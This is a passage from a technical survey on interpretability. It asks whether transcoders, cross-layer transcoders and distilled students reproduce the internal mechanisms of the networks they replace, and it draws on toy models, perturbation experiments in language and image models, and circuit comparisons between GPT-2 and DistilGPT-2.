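A transcoder has to reproduce the target's internal state layer by layer, which is the main reason to hope it also works the way the target does. Researchers can check this properly only where they already know the target's mechanism, which in practice means very small networks. In two such networks, transcoders fitted their training data closely but used a different mechanism from the target. One memorised an answer that the target computes, and the other skipped one of the target's steps.

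### A memorised answer

The target in Olah's toy model replaces every number in a list with its absolute value. It uses two neurons for each position i in the list:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If xᵢ is −0.5, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.5. No position affects any other.

Most of the training inputs are random lists in which each xᵢ is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. When trained on these alone, a transcoder recovers the target's neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the inputs copies of a single list,

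p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …]

and the transcoder learned an extra feature that is active on p and writes the answer for p:

y = p · ReLU(k (p·x) − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three inputs, and k and b are constants that the transcoder learns. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The target has no such feature, since it processes p the same way as any other list.

The feature forms because it makes p cheaper to represent. The target's own method needs three active features on p, one for each 1, while the datapoint feature can do the job alone. The sparsity penalty roughly counts active features, so the transcoder saves about two units of penalty each time p occurs. If p makes up a fraction r of the training data and λ is the weight on the penalty, the average saving per input is about

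2 × λ × r

Memorising p benefits the transcoder only if p is repeated and there is a sparsity penalty. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether datapoint features formed. To benefit, the transcoder must also keep its ordinary features for the first three positions inactive on p, or it would write the answer twice. Those features shifted in this way, so memorising one input also distorted features that would otherwise have been right.

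To see the error, take k = 1 and b = 2, and suppose that no other feature is active near p. At p the first three inputs add up to 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and the output is [1, 1, 1], which is correct. Now lower x₁ to 0.9. The sum is 2.9 and the activation is 0.9. The transcoder outputs [0.9, 0.9, 0.9] instead of the target's [0.9, 1, 1], because a single activation sets all three of its outputs.

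Training rarely exposes this mistake, because the data contain many copies of p and almost no other lists close to it. If each position is non-zero a tenth of the time, only about one random list in eight million has its first three numbers all above 0.9.

Language models very likely memorise some texts, as Olah points out, and a faithful transcoder of such a model should contain datapoint features for them. But a datapoint feature could look the same if the target hadn't memorised the text, so finding one in the transcoder doesn't show that the target has memorised anything.

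### Matching slopes as well as outputs

At p, the target and the transcoder give the same output but respond differently to small changes in the input. The Jacobian measures these responses, and each entry below is the change in one output per unit of change in one input near p.

| | Target: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Transcoder: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
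| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a second penalty to the transcoder's training:

‖J(target) − J(transcoder)‖²

The penalty at p is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. Six of the nine entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6, although the reconstruction error at p is zero.

It might seem more direct to compare the weights, but different weights can describe the same layer. Someone could reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing what the layer does. Neither change affects the Jacobian, which for a ReLU layer is

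J = Σ (output weights)(input weights)ᵀ, over the neurons active on that input

Across many inputs, the Jacobian also shows which neurons are active together, so it contains most of what a researcher would want from the weights, in a form that allows comparison.

Computing the full penalty would take an enormous number of operations. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has a Jacobian with 16 million entries, which can differ for every token. Olah's version instead multiplies the difference between the Jacobians by a random vector and squares the length of the result, which on average gives the full penalty. In the example, suppose each entry of the vector is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The squared length is 12 when all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise, so the average is 6.

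With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared from the toy transcoder, though the ordinary features for the first three positions stayed slightly off. However, a transcoder can fix its Jacobian without fixing its mechanism by using features such as ReLU(50x − 49.99). At x = 1, this feature has a slope of 50 but an activation of only 0.01, so a penalty on activation size barely affects it. A penalty closer to a true count of active features makes using such features less advantageous.

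A perfect Jacobian match may not be desirable. If the target spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the target's Jacobian to contain one large component for the active feature and nine small ones caused by the sharing. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would have to reproduce the small components too. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who measured Jacobians in Gemma models, also see little benefit in a perfect match. Olah presents the proposal as preliminary and with low confidence.

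Transcoders do better in some tests where the true mechanism is known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a transformer in which each MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron. A transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than that of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same outputs, and the average similarity between its vectors and the true ones was 52.6% higher. But this target is sparse, so the sparsity penalty pushes the transcoder towards the true mechanism. In Olah's model, the true mechanism uses three neurons where one feature would do, so the penalty pushes the transcoder away from it.

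### Two steps merged into one

Olah's transcoder covers a single layer. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, because its features can write to later layers as well. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), which began as a one-week project, shows what can go wrong. Georg Lange and the other researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes

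(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If they are the other way round, f is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron,

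i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only when both XORs are true.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Four features each activated on one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and four others covered the cases where an XOR is false.

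Take the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, for which the answer is true.

| | Target | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | e = 1, g = 1 | e = 1, g = 1 |
| After the second layer | i = 1 | i = 1 |
| Second layer's result if we first set e to 0 | i = 0 | i = 1 |

The transcoder matches the target's state after every layer, so a layer-by-layer comparison can't reveal that their mechanisms differ. With no reconstruction errors, an attribution graph would also get perfect completeness and replacement scores, but it would omit the path the target uses, from the XOR results to the final answer. Cutting the connection between the target's two layers left the target unable to compute the answer.

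They also trained a separate transcoder for each layer. The one for the second layer could have read a, b, c and d, which were still in the residual stream, but it learned to read only e, f, g and h. It reproduced both steps correctly.

Readers of an online version of the work questioned how much the missing step matters. One wanted to see inputs on which the transcoder gives a wrong output, such as values other than 1 and −1, and cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange thought the test worth trying, but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct outputs, since different procedures can agree on every input, as the two sorting programs do. Another reader suggested that one layer could compute the whole function anyway, and Lange answered that a transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved the task. As the table's last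 row shows, this transcoder would mislead anyone who wanted to change an answer by disabling an XOR.

### Why an extra decoder costs so little

The transcoder's training loss penalises each active feature by tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a), where a is its activation and d is all its decoder vectors joined into one. Suppose a first-layer feature writes only to its own layer and the quantity inside the tanh is 2, which gives a penalty of 0.96. Giving it a second decoder of the same length, so that it also writes to the next layer, makes the joined vector √2 times as long. The quantity rises to 2.83, but the penalty rises only to 0.99. A separate feature in the second layer would add another 0.96. Skipping the intermediate step therefore almost halves the total penalty, provided the outputs still match. Some transcoders keep a fixed number of the most active features instead of using this penalty, so they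 can give a feature extra decoders without being penalised.

The researchers' preferred remedy is to add up the lengths of the decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors, so that writing to two layers is penalized as much as using two features. This may not help much, since a reader who tried it on transcoders for Qwen 3, a family of open models, saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers. The tanh could explain this, because it never exceeds 1. In the example, adding the lengths would raise the tanh's input to 4, but the penalty would still be only 0.999.

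Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a full cross-layer transcoder needs decoders for 3,240 combinations of reading and writing layers, and a limit of five layers cuts this to about 400. Training then takes much less compute, and a feature can no longer jump over most of the network, though it can still skip a step within its five layers.

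Shortcuts also become less practical as problems grow, because the lookup table grows exponentially with the number of XORs. The toy network has two XORs, each of which can be true in two ways, so it needs only four entries for the true cases. Ten XORs would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and in a language model the number could quickly exceed the millions of features in a large transcoder. The researchers accept that lookup tables may be infeasible on bigger problems. If so, shortcuts should be most common for text that appears often enough to justify its own feature, much as Olah's transcoder memorised a list only when it was repeated.

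### Repetition or a real step?

Ameisen and colleagues merged layers in their cross-layer transcoders partly to shorten the chains in their graphs, so the average path in their comparison had 2.3 steps rather than 3.7.

In Ameisen and colleagues' example, the per-layer graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaces them all with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read and avoids the risk that one missing feature in a long chain will stop researchers from tracing it further back. But the cross-layer graph also omits an interaction that appears in the per-layer graph, where Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then keep reinforcing each other. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the target works this way, the cross-layer transcoder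 is unfaithful to it.

It matters whether a later layer repeats a concept or uses it to compute another. If several layers add to the same Copenhagen direction, treating them as one loses little. But Denmark is a different concept in a different direction, so a graph that omits it may omit a real step. To tell the two cases apart, the XOR researchers recommend blocking what the later layer receives from the earlier one. The behaviour should survive if the later layer only repeats the concept, and fail if it needs the earlier result. This test was easy in their toy network, where every value had its own direction. In a language model, researchers would first have to find the right directions.

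So far, the evidence from language models is indirect. The XOR paper trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small in the same way, with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while in the per-layer version the numbers were similar across layers. The paper also compared existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. With the per-layer transcoders, contributions to the model's top prediction built up steadily through the network, but with the cross-layer transcoder almost all of them came from the first two layers.

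Both results fit the theory that cross-layer transcoders skip steps. They could also have a harmless cause, since collapsing a chain of repeated features into its first layer also moves activity towards the start of the network. The GPT-2 comparison is better controlled, because different groups trained the Gemma transcoders.

### Grammar or memory in a software licence

The most detailed comparison uses the MIT licence, a short standard text included with much free software, which permits users to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the text and predicts "sell" after "and/or" with near certainty. The two kinds of transcoder suggest different explanations for this prediction.

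In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of the word "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs in general, and together they produce "sell". Some of the input comes directly from words specific to the licence, which may reflect memorisation. The researchers concluded that the prediction comes largely from ordinary grammar, with a correction from memory. The cross-layer graph also has a feature for saying "sell", but its connections lead mostly to features in the first two layers that identify particular words or are active almost everywhere, which makes the prediction look like simple recall.

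The researchers tested the verb features outside the licence. The features were active where expected in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and active in none of 20 comparison prompts. Suppressing them moderately in the target changed "sell" to "selling". In a licence the researchers invented, the same suppression made the model favour words such as "publishing" and "licensing". They found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph.

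These results are good evidence that the target can use a general representation of verb form, and that this representation was missing from the cross-layer graph. They don't settle how much the target relies on it when reciting the real licence, because intervening on a feature can change the output even if the feature normally contributes little. The researchers acknowledge that the model might really use a shallow lookup, and that the intermediate steps might be artefacts of the per-layer transcoders. Olah's example shows that a transcoder for a single layer can also be unfaithful. Lange also finds it puzzling that cross-layer transcoders do badly on memorised sequences, since such text should be easy for them if they simply store it in a lookup table.

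### A task that researchers had partly worked out

For one task in GPT-2 small, we can compare the transcoder's mechanism with an earlier account of the model's own. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones, whatever the starting year is.

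Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and looked for the same behaviour. The transcoder had relevant features, but they split the task differently. The most influential feature for the answer "18" mainly promotes numbers above 60 and depends little on the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another contributes only when the starting year ends in 06 to 14, and then promotes numbers from about 10 to 30 and suppresses larger ones. A third promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

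Lindsey and colleagues think the narrow features probably result from how sparse transcoders are trained. How the features were selected may also have contributed. Goodfire chose them from the graph for a single prompt, the one with 1711, so it was likely to find features specialised for numbers near 11, whereas Hanna, Liu and Variengien had combined results from many prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that the Goodfire researchers note that studying graphs for many inputs together could give a more general view of the circuit. Even then, features that each cover a small range could add up to the right comparison without the target model dividing the numbers into those ranges.

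## Do replacement models and their originals respond alike when perturbed?

The most direct test of a replacement model is to make the same change inside it and the target, then compare the results. In the XOR network, this test exposed a fault that no comparison of outputs could reveal. In real language models, the two respond fairly similarly one layer after the change, but the similarity declines steadily in later layers. In the open models researchers have examined, the transcoder features that best match the target's behaviour are often near-copies of the target's neurons.

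### Changing a feature that the target doesn't have

A transcoder's features aren't parts of the original network, so researchers can alter a feature there only by changing the network's MLP outputs. This is awkward with a cross-layer transcoder, because one feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original network, part of layer 3's output may be a response to layer 2's. If researchers changed layer 2's output and then added the feature's full effect at layer 3, they would count that response twice. Over many layers, the error could become large.

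Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting by fixing the altered outputs in advance for a chosen range of layers, as they did in the acronym test. However, this also overwrites real knock-on effects within that range. The range can't cover the whole model, because no MLP layer would then be free to respond.

As in the acronym test, a feature's direct effect on the next feature is almost guaranteed to match the graph. Suppose the graph shows feature A activating feature B, which activates feature C, which makes a word more likely. A's activation is 2, and each unit adds 0.6 to B's input, so the edge weight is 1.2. Changing A's activation to −2 should lower B's input by 2.4, and it does. Researchers alter the target's residual stream along A's decoder vector, then measure B by applying the transcoder's encoder to that stream, so the same dot product gives both the prediction and the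 result. Ameisen and colleagues say they get the effect on B "for free". Only the changes in C and in the word's probability depend on how the target's own layers respond.

An experiment on "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku tested how perturbing some features affects later ones. In the attribution graph, one path works out the last digit of the sum from the 6 and the 9, while other paths estimate the sum's size. Reversing the features for the 6 weakened the later features for a sum ending in 5 and left the size estimates mostly intact, as the graph predicted. The model then confidently answered 98 instead of 95, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the 9 instead gave 91, not the 92 expected if the model were adding the remaining digit to itself. The experiment therefore supports the separation between the paths but doesn't show exactly what the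 original model computes along them.

### Predicting which features matter

Hand-picked examples can't show how often such predictions hold, so Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. They compared the change in each later feature with the influence the graph assigned to that pair, including influence through other features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put all the pairs in the right order and 0 would mean its order was no better than chance.

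This is good evidence that the graphs correctly identify which features influence which others. It is weaker evidence about mechanism, because a rank correlation ignores the size of effects. A graph that overstated every effect tenfold would get the same score. The comparison also ignored signs, so it couldn't distinguish a feature that excites another from one that suppresses it. Some of the pairs were only a layer or two apart, where a match is close to automatic, and this probably raised the correlation.

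The graphs also predicted how much ablating a feature would change the target's final output. Influence along all paths predicted this change better than the direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. Tracing the intermediate steps therefore provided information that a list of the most active features would not have.

### How quickly the two models diverge

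A broader test compares the models' whole internal states. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the 18-layer research model and its local replacement in the same way at one token, then measured how each model's state changed at every later layer. The two models match exactly before the perturbation, so any difference afterward comes from how they respond to it.

One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the target's and surrogate's states had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A surrogate that didn't respond at all would have an error of 1. For example, if the target's state changes by (1, 0) and the surrogate's by (0.8, 0.6), the changes are equally large but point 37 degrees apart. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, and the squared error is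 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4.

A similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence that the two models respond alike if much of it comes from the residual stream, which carries a perturbation forward in both models even if no layer responds to it. Suppose the perturbation has length 1, and the target's next layer responds by adding 0.75 at right angles to it. A surrogate whose layer did not respond to the perturbation would still have a cosine similarity of 1 / √(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8. The real transcoder probably does better than this surrogate, but the similarity still needs a baseline.

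Over later layers, the replacement model's changes gradually drifted from the target's in direction and became badly wrong in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes went wrong because the local replacement model freezes the factors that rescale the residual stream, whereas the target recalculates them after a perturbation. If so, part of the failure comes from how they corrected the model for one prompt rather than from the features. They conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level", with substantial room for improvement.

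Larger transcoders reconstructed the target's activations better, but their responses to perturbations were slightly less faithful. Lower reconstruction error therefore didn't bring the mechanisms closer together, and anyone choosing between transcoders by that measure alone could pick the less faithful one.

Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. The per-layer transcoders had lower error one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest ones the error then accumulated slightly faster. Neither design did clearly better on this test. The test also can't show whether either design handles attention correctly, because the researchers froze the attention patterns in both models.

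### Why researchers had to push so hard

Other tests, like the acronym test, needed strong interventions. Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero barely changed the target's answer. When they added a feature that wasn't active on a prompt, they often gave it a much higher activation than it normally has. They describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc.

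They suspect that each intervention captures only part of the mechanism, even when the features play the role that the graph gives them. If ten features and an error term all carry information about a word, changing three features leaves the rest in place, and changing those three more strongly can compensate. Changing more of the relevant features at ordinary strength could test whether the stronger change just exploits a path that the target barely uses, but this is difficult when some of the information is in error terms.

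### Features that copy neurons

These tests treat the transcoder as a whole, but some of its features may be more faithful than others. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features are near-copies of single neurons in the layer that the transcoder replaces. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis, with those of the same neuron. In one transcoder about two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 9% of the features but 64% of the feature activations.

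Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians to see which transcoder features respond like the original layer. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term per active feature, so they could calculate it separately for any group of features and measure its cosine similarity to the original layer's Jacobian. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about 0.3 for the neuron features alone, and only about 0.05 for all the other features together. The original layer's most active neurons, limited to the number of active features in the transcoder, scored higher than the full transcoder, by 0.1 to 0.2 in late layers of the six transcoders tested.

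So most of the measured match comes from features that resemble parts the target already has. But the remaining features aren't necessarily wrong, because a perfect Jacobian match may not be desirable when neurons serve several features at once. Jacobians also describe only responses to very small changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski list as a limitation that they made no comparison under larger interventions, so their 0.3 isn't directly comparable to the 0.8 that Ameisen and colleagues measured on a different model.

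They also examined features that write to multiple layers, using two published cross-layer transcoders for small models. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its encoder resembled any single neuron's. They treat this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. This is consistent with the concern that such features skip steps, but a feature that correctly combined the work of several layers might not match a single neuron either.

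### A better replacement made of neurons

If neuron features do most of the work, researchers might manage without the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most strongly active neurons in each layer, typically a few dozen per token, and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, this alone worked badly. They then trained a linear map for each layer to correct the pruned output:

ŷ = W y + b

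Here y is the output of the remaining neurons, and W and b are the trained correction. Neurons adjusted this way had lower KL divergence than transcoders but higher reconstruction error. Extra correction terms reduced the reconstruction error without improving KL divergence, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained with a penalty on KL divergence as well as on reconstruction error, and the published transcoders didn't get this extra training. The result is still impressive for such a simple correction. The remaining neurons also come from the target itself, so they can't be artifacts of the surrogate. However, the map W is new and could compensate for missing neurons in ways that the target doesn't.

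### Would another training run find the same features?

A finding from one transcoder is less convincing if it disappears when the transcoder is retrained. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder in the pair had a feature with a closely matching encoder and decoder. Some transcoders used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each token, and others used JumpReLU.

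| Type and number of features | Features that recur | Recurring features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| TopK, 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| TopK, 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 | 67,000 | at most 13,000 |

In the smaller TopK transcoders, most recurring features were neuron features. Making the transcoder much larger added few recurring features, and at a million features, about 98% did not recur. Anyone using such a transcoder to build an explanation has good reason to check the explanation against another seed.

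With JumpReLU, by contrast, far more features recurred, and at least four in five of those didn't match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge they haven't worked out what these features are. The result weakens their broader claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the target, especially since Ameisen and colleagues also used JumpReLU. But a recurring feature isn't necessarily faithful, because two transcoders trained with the same sparsity penalty could learn the same shortcut, just as Olah's penalty encouraged a transcoder to memorise a repeated list.

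The starting weights help explain why so many TopK features fail to recur. After training, encoders that didn't match a neuron still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions. Unrelated directions in 2,560 dimensions almost always have a similarity near zero, so many of these features had kept much of their starting direction. In the JumpReLU transcoder that was checked, most of the features still in use had moved substantially.

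Shabalin and Piotrowski then initialized each TopK feature close to a neuron's direction instead of randomly. At the end of training, 92% of encoders had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after random initialization. The transcoder also reached the same training loss faster. Two very different sets of features can therefore meet the training objective about equally well, so researchers can't use the objective to determine which set is closer to the target's mechanism.

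### Removing the features for addition

Addition lets researchers test transcoder features against a known mechanism. Earlier work traced base-10 addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write to a small set of directions in the layer's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the 87 features in a published transcoder that write most strongly to those directions. Of these, 63 closely matched neurons and 24 matched them less well. Shabalin and Piotrowski then subtracted the features' contributions from Llama's MLP output and tested how well it added.

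| Removed from the target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| Only the 63 neuron-like features | 75.2% |
| Only the other 24 features | little change |

Removing all 87 features did almost as much damage as removing the neurons, so the transcoder captured most of the output that the target needs for addition. But the researchers selected the features by where they write, so the test doesn't show that the features compute this output the way the neurons do. The features' activations provide better evidence. Across all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99, the activations of the 63 neuron-like features had an average correlation of 0.78 with those of their matching neurons.

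The other 24 features seem to matter once the 63 are gone. Removing the 63 alone caused a drop of 19 percentage points, while removing all 87 caused a drop of 64. The 24 may carry a partial backup of the signal in the 63, or the target may tolerate losing some of the signal and fail only when too little remains. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training, because removing them on their own had no noticeable effect. But under either explanation, testing a group of features on its own can make it look unimportant when it isn't.

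### What transcoders add

Transcoders do better than single neurons at isolating common two-word phrases such as "social security". For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron in Gemma 3 4B's early layers that best detected the phrase, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. That text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in none for neurons. A small group of neurons could still detect the phrases very accurately, but no neuron was dedicated to one phrase.

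The advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, one type of transcoder succeeded on 21.7% of phrases and an ordinary TopK transcoder on 2.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski are also unsure how much the target model represents such features. A dedicated feature for a frequent phrase could be a product of the sparsity penalty, like Olah's datapoint feature.

Transcoders can also separate meanings that a neuron mixes together. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons are active in layer 22. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "red". A TopK transcoder had features that responded specifically to "red". The decoder of one was roughly

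0.68 × (red/transparent neuron) + 0.38 × (colour neuron) + two smaller terms

This combination had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's decoder, compared with 0.73 for the red/transparent neuron alone. The feature gives researchers a clearer label and can still be traced to the target's parts. This is a single case, however, and a different published transcoder for the same model kept "red" and "transparent" mixed.

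Shabalin and Piotrowski's results come mostly from English text and from base models, which haven't been trained further to be assistants. Their main tests also leave out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP neurons for each token, and this is a significant gap because many leading open models have this design.

### Linking a readable model to an ordinary one

Transcoder graphs leave attention patterns unexplained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained whole transformers, attention included, with most weights fixed at zero to make circuits easier to trace. They also linked one of these sparse models to an existing dense model, which had no such restriction.

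The links, called bridges, sit at successive points in the network. Each has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back. Training favors good predictions when a run starts in one model and switches to the other. Researchers can then change a readable unit in the sparse model, translate the change through a bridge, and see how the dense model responds. In a few simple tasks on computer code, such as choosing the correct closing quotation mark, the dense model's predictions shifted in the expected direction. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

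Like a transcoder, the sparse model could still take different steps from the dense model between one matching point and the next. A successful edit shows that the dense model responds to the translated direction, but not that it normally computes that direction through the sparse model's circuit.

### Perturbing an image generator

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extends replacement models to an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into a picture in four steps. Its early layers process the prompt and the image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. The researchers trained transcoders for both streams in the first 16 of the model's 57 layers and traced which earlier features activate a chosen feature.

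Their interventions let more of the target respond than the language-model tests do. Only the MLP layer containing the altered feature runs through its transcoder, and everything else, including attention, runs normally. The researchers judge the finished image, so an effect has to persist through dozens of layers that the graph doesn't cover. For the main experiments, people labelled the images without knowing which intervention had produced them.

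The graphs predicted when an intervention would work. On average, the text stream supplied 90% of the influence in the first step and 5% in the last. Suppressing the prompt's cat features during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of 36 images, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. Earlier research had found that the prompt matters mostly at the start, so this result confirms that the graphs can recover a known pattern.

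Another graph contained a feature, active on the word "dog", that seemed to suppress cat features. Reversing this feature on prompts for a dog produced no cats in 36 attempts. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 of 36 images but produced only one cat. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36% of cases. This suggests that the suppressor has a real effect in the target. However, Mazur and colleagues point out that the combined test also used different strengths.

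Those strengths were extreme. The researchers multiplied feature activations by values as low as −80, compared with −1 to −5 in the acronym experiment. Changes this large could break the image without revealing much about how the model normally produces it. A control in the reflection experiment offers some reassurance. Suppressing two features that the graph ranked as unimportant left all 85 images unchanged, while suppressing the important features at the same strength removed or weakened reflections. Mazur and colleagues also compared the graphs' rankings with the effects of ablations in the original model. The rank correlation was between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on the graphs' size limit, which is close to the 0.72 for language.

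The researchers also checked whether using the graph to choose features worked better than simpler methods. Image models often ignore an unusual colour in a prompt, so a request for a white stop sign tends to produce a red one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red and three others, varying how they chose the three, and tested each choice on 240 images.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
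|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red, plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red, plus three that are often active alongside it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red, plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Features chosen using the graph produced the requested colour slightly more often than features that were often active alongside red, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The graph-chosen features had a clearer advantage in destroying fewer objects. In two other image generators, with a vision-language model as the judge, they did better on both measures. Even so, most of the improvement in the original experiment could be achieved without tracing a circuit, so successful steering is only modest evidence that the graph describes the mechanism correctly.

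## Do distilled students keep their teacher's mechanisms?

Researchers fit a replacement model to its target layer by layer, but they usually fit a distilled student only to its teacher's final outputs. In the most closely studied pair of language models, the student kept some of the teacher's attention heads, lost others, and depended on the ones it kept more heavily than the teacher did. It may have kept those heads because its makers copied them from the teacher before training.

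### What the student has to match

Standard distillation compares the two models' probabilities on the same inputs. If zᵢ is the score (or logit) that a model gives to option i, its probabilities are

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become about 87%, 12% and 2% at T = 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 2, so a higher temperature makes the student pay for errors on the teacher's less likely options too. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect training, the student's loss is

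α × (error on the true labels) + (1 − α) × T² × KL(teacher ‖ student)

where α sets the balance between being right and imitating the teacher. Nothing in this formula refers to layers, heads or features. A student with half the teacher's layers can't repeat its steps one for one anyway, so it has to merge steps, skip them or use a different method.

Distilled students often don't even match their teacher's outputs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled a group of five image classifiers into one, and their best method reached only 86% agreement on new images. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the group nearly as well, so much of the agreement came from both classifying the images correctly. When teacher and student had the same architecture, the student was sometimes more accurate, which is possible only if it doesn't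 copy the teacher exactly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that closer agreement goes with larger gains in accuracy when data are scarce, though agreement again fell short of 100%.

Stanton and colleagues concluded that the students matched their teacher poorly mainly because training got stuck. They started students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mixture, the student ended up far from the teacher, but when they made up three-eighths or more, agreement approached 100%. Starting the student from the same random weights as the teacher made no difference (77.1% agreement, against 77.2% without them).

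### Two circuits in GPT-2 and its student

*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compares the 12-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2, on two tasks for which researchers had already worked out GPT-2's circuit.

In the name task, the model must complete "Mary and John went to the store. John gave milk to" with "Mary". Some of GPT-2's heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer later heads away from that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. In the year task, with the war that began in 1711, early heads encode the starting year, and later heads and MLPs use it to favour larger numbers.

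| | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name task: accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Name task: average lead of the right name's score | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Year task: accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Year task: probability given to later years | 0.855 | 0.750 |
| Perplexity on simple stories | 11.5 | 17.6 |

On the name task the student scored below chance, so it tended to prefer the wrong name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, but have not tested, that it favours whichever name occurs more often. They searched for student heads that might have replaced the name movers. The attention patterns of the best candidates correlated with the teacher's at up to 0.78, but none of the candidates attended selectively to the right name.

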